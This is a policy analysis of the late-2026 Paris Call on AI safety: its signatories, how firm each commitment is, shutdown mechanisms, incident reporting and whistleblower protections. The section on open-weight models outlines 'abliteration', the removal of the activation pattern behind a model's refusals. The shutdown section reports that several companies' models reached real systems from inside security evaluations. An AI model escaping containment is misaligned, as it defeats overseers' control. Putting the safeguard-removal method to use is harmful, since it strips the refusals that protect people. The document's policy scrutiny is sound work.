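Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry to the Élysée, under the title "Global Tech Thinkers". The meeting was more political than that suggests. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), Macron brought together the leaders of eight other states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD also took part.

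The heads of seven companies also took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, and people from civil society joined them. Macron put the total at about 50, some in Paris and some on video.

The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the leaders' lunch with AI companies at the Évian summit in June. Like the lunch, the meeting included both leaders and executives. The published accounts of the foreign ministers' session mention only governments.

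No published account names a foreign minister at the Élysée meeting. One may have attended, since the communiqué identifies fewer than half of the 50 participants, but the governments it lists sent their leaders, except the United States, which sent its treasury secretary. The Dutch foreign ministry published the text for its government the next day.

It is unclear whether the two meetings overlapped, because neither has a published starting time. The Egyptian foreign minister had probably finished speaking in the AI session by 16:50 Paris time. At 18:18, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, described the Élysée discussion in the past tense.

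A third event, the Paris Peace Forum, may add to the confusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the announcement came on the opening day of this annual conference on international cooperation, where AI was a main topic. But Macron convened the Élysée meeting himself.

### What the signatories promised

The Call is not a treaty, so even its firmest promises are political rather than legal. The verbs still matter, because critics can hardly accuse a government of breaking a promise if it only "recognized" something rather than "committed" to it. The table sorts the main provisions by verb, following the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

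| Provision | Who undertakes it | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | All signatories | "are committed to establishing" | Firm |
| Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Firm |
| Role of the international evaluation network | All signatories | "recognize" | Weak |
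| Compliance with national authorities' safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Firm |
| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Weak |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Firm |
| Support for independent evaluation | Developers | "commit", but only "where appropriate" | Firm verb with a large exception |
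| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Firm |
| Risk that users remove a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge" | Weak |
| Continuous internal monitoring and testing | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Weak |
| Governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | "are committed to working on" | Firm about the effort, not the result |
| Stronger arrangements for reporting incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Weak |
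| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Firm |

The Paris Call refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but sets no deadline for any of these promises. It also provides no budget or penalties and assigns nobody to check progress.

### Evaluation

The common framework is meant to rest on shared technical standards and testing tools that keep up with the models. The repository "could" hold the results of stress tests and risk assessments, along with protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A government without a testing institute could then read and compare other countries' results. That may be the most useful part of the Call for Sierra Leone, which is not a founder of the evaluation network.

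The repository's usefulness depends on what counts as "non-sensitive", which the signatories did not define. A result showing that a model can break into a certain kind of network is valuable to other governments, but an evaluator has good reason to withhold it from a public site. The repository might therefore contain mostly methods and reassuring results, while alarming results circulate privately or not at all. The signatories also did not decide who would run it.

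The framework covers more kinds of danger than the G7 ministers' declaration, as the press summarised it. Both texts deal with misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Call adds growing autonomy and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and explicitly mentions loss of control. Canada, France, Japan and Britain thus accepted a warning about loss of control in the Call that does not appear in press summaries of the declaration they agreed with the United States, Germany and Italy at almost the same time.

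### Responsibility and shutdown

The Call makes each participant in the AI industry responsible according to its role. The broadest promise is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. How much this demands depends on what each country has already done. A developer would have to meet a government's detailed standards anyway, and has nothing to comply with if the government has set none. Britain, for example, wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

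Developers made their own promise to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is consistent with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic already let Britain's AI Security Institute test some of their models, so they could argue that they already keep this promise. A company that has never allowed outside evaluation could also argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practices. The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has fewer qualifications, though the signatories did not specify how much detail a developer must give or whether it must disclose this information before release.

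The promise of fail-safe mechanisms is more concrete. Developers must be able to restrict, pause or shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models reached real systems from inside security evaluations. A developer that can quickly shut down a running model could limit the damage in such a case, if someone notices in time.

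The signatories agreed on having a switch, but they named no test result or type of incident that would oblige a developer to stop training or withdraw a model. Each company therefore decides for itself when to use the switch. The switch also cannot stop copies of a model that have been stolen or that the developer has published.

Open-weight models raise a related problem, which the signatories discussed under its technical name, "abliteration". Researchers have found that a model's refusal of dangerous requests can depend largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Someone with the weights can find and remove that pattern, and the model then answers requests it used to refuse while keeping most of its other abilities. Developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of dealing with it while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety work. No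 reliable way to prevent such changes is in general use, so a firmer commitment might have meant promising not to publish strong models at all. Companies that publish weights, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, would have found that hard to sign.

Governments were just as cautious about liability. They "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If an American company's model disrupted hospitals in Norway, the victims would want to know whether they could sue the developer or only the local firm that installed the model, and in which country's courts. The signatories left these questions open. They presented clearer law as a way to protect those affected and give AI companies legal certainty.

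The signatories also left a gap by not defining "developers of frontier models". Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, and Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other developers' models, could reasonably say that most of the developers' promises were not meant for them.

### Incident reporting and whistleblowers

The Paris Call on AI safety says governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but its details are much weaker. The signatories see value in classifying incidents in the same way and in promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation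 mechanism would help". They have not agreed that they need such a mechanism, or that companies must report to it within a certain number of hours.

The weak wording is a little surprising, since France had reportedly proposed a G7 group for exchanging information and the United States, which had rejected the proposal, did not sign the Call. American opposition may still have influenced the drafting, because Bessent took part in the meeting, but no published account describes the negotiations.

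A case in the news that Monday illustrates how faster warnings could help. France accused Iran of an October cyberattack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 supermarkets, which spoiled food and started equipment fires, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The magazine reported this separately from the AI talks, but it is the sort of serious cyber incident the signatories had in mind. A quick technical warning, which can go out before a government is ready to name a culprit, would let shops in other countries check the same equipment.

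The firmest promise governments made on their own is on whistleblowers. They will give employees and others a secure, confidential way to report systemic risks. Anyone with reasonable grounds for concern should be protected from legal action and reprisals at work. A confidential telephone line or mailbox is fairly easy to set up, but protecting someone's job usually requires employment law, and governments did not say they would change theirs.

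The protection would also not cover many of the people with the most to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters and much of their staff in the United States, whose government made no such promise. However, a British channel could be open to Google DeepMind employees in London, even though Google has not signed.

### Two lists of signatories

Governments published two different lists within a day. On Monday evening, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also named ten companies and four civil society organisations. The civil society organisations were LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation; SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks; AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and safety researchers together; and Ifri, a French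 institute of international relations.

The Government of the Netherlands published a longer list of states late the next morning, which included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All nine leaders at the Élysée meeting, counting Macron, had therefore signed. The nine companies on the Dutch list are:

- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, from the United States
- Hugging Face, a company with French founders and an American base
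- Mistral AI, from France
- Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models
- Cohere, from Canada
- Domyn, from Italy
- Synthesia, from Britain

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, took part in the meeting and was on the Canadian list but is missing from the Dutch one. The four civil society organisations are also missing from the Dutch list. Sakana may have withdrawn, or the Dutch ministry may have left it out, and neither has explained the difference. Some press reports did not reflect the additions. On the Tuesday evening, Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies.

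The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one on the Élysée website add "verification", meaning ways to check that others are keeping their promises. The word appears in a description of what participants agreed on, not in the commitments, so it creates no new duty. But it brings the Call a little closer to September's Call for Control, whose signatories also wanted verification.

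The Canadian prime minister's office said the Call remained open to new endorsements. No further state or company is known to have joined by early December.

### The Call and the AI session compared

Four of the twelve states whose foreign ministers France brought together in Paris are on the list, and all four are G7 members.

| States | On the Paris Call | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| G7 members | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | Germany, Italy, United States |
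| Invited partners at the ministers' meeting | None | Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Ukraine |
| Other states | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | |

The European Union took part in the ministers' meeting but is not on the list either. None of the missing governments is known to have given a reason. The United States reportedly rejected France's proposal in the G7, but that was a different plan and does not explain why Washington did not sign this text. The Élysée did not name Germany, Italy or any of the five guests among the participants in Macron's meeting, and it is not publicly known whether France invited them or asked them to sign.

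A general reluctance to sign texts on AI safety does not easily explain some of the absences. Germany had signed the more demanding Call for Control in September, and Canada is the only G7 state that signed both texts. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies made safety commitments that the Paris Call's signatories cited as groundwork. Black Forest Labs and Domyn, two companies from the absent European G7 states, signed the Paris Call, but their signatures do not commit their governments.

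The American companies' signatures partly make up for their government's absence. Anthropic and OpenAI can publish test results, build shutdown mechanisms and give evaluators access without waiting for the US government. Since the June export controls, it is less clear how freely they can share a model, or sensitive details about it, with a foreign government. The Call does not address what a company should do if a national order conflicts with it.

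Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta and China have not signed. Google is one of the three leading American developers, and it is missing although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been at the Évian lunch. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and none of those companies is on the list either. These absences especially weaken the passage on removing safeguards, because the developers whose models people could most usefully alter have not acknowledged the problem in this text.

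The United States accepted the foreign ministers' declaration, but the only known undertaking in its AI passage is to keep talking. The Call contains real promises, but the American government and most of the states at the AI session did not sign it.

### Reactions

The best-documented criticism came from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which said the Call was too weak. Stanciuc also pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk. In the text, the signatories did not agree to rule out any model capability or use.

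CeSIA had already asked for such limits on 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, when it joined AI Safety Connect and The Future Society, another AI governance group, in publishing AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The concern is that this process could move faster than people can test or correct the systems. The statement also cited the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters wanted governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026.

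The Paris Call does not mention recursive self-improvement. Its closest provisions include growing autonomy among the risks to evaluate, and training and internal use among the situations in which a developer must be able to stop a model. These provisions could help someone interrupt a dangerous research run, but they do not restrict a company from starting one.

Of the three organisations behind the September statement, AI Safety Connect endorsed the Call and CeSIA criticised it. The two positions are compatible, since an organisation can want firm limits and still support a weaker text that gets governments and companies to compare their tests. One practical reason to start with evaluation is that a shared limit means little if each country measures the capability differently. CeSIA's objection is harder to answer on timing, because the signatories set no date for the framework and did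 not promise that limits would follow.

No company or government that signed is known to have replied publicly to CeSIA. Macron's account, posted on X that Monday, was much more positive. He wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility.

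That overstated the result. Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The signatories mostly recognised the value of sharing alerts better, and they left anything sensitive out of public evaluation. Open Magazine was closer to the text when it reported that participants had agreed on "the need" to share alerts more effectively.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was cautious in public. The Prime Minister's Office reported that he had thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, spoken of AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia, and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Its account does not mention signing a declaration, and Britain was not on the list that Canada published about 80 minutes later. Burnham said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20.

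### Follow-up by early December

Four weeks after the signing, there was no public sign of the shared repository, the common framework or a new channel for whistleblowers. It is too early to judge the Call a failure, but because it sets no deadlines, it will be difficult to say when enough time has passed.

France's next large technology meeting, on 2 December, was a summit of technology companies and investors chaired by Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). The same day, the president's office published a "Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness". This text concerns Europe's industrial position and is separate from the Paris Call on AI safety. France had also used the name "Paris Call" in 2018, for a declaration on security in cyberspace.

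Britain did the most visible work on the Call's subjects, through its own plan for the G20. On 30 November Burnham said people must remain able to direct advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The Paris Call includes all three in some form, so Britain could start from its text and press for firmer wording.

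Burnham has tied much of British policy to the outcome. Business Quarter reported that the government would put the international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, although MPs were pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks drag on, a British law might be delayed too.

The negotiations will be harder than Macron's, because the G20 includes the United States, China and several other states that did not sign in Paris. On 4 December Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Burnham's plan had four basic principles of oversight and would have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from large technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The headline called the plan a "coalition of the willing". If Britain settles for the countries ready to sign, it may get an agreement sooner, but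 that agreement could have much the same gaps as the Paris Call.
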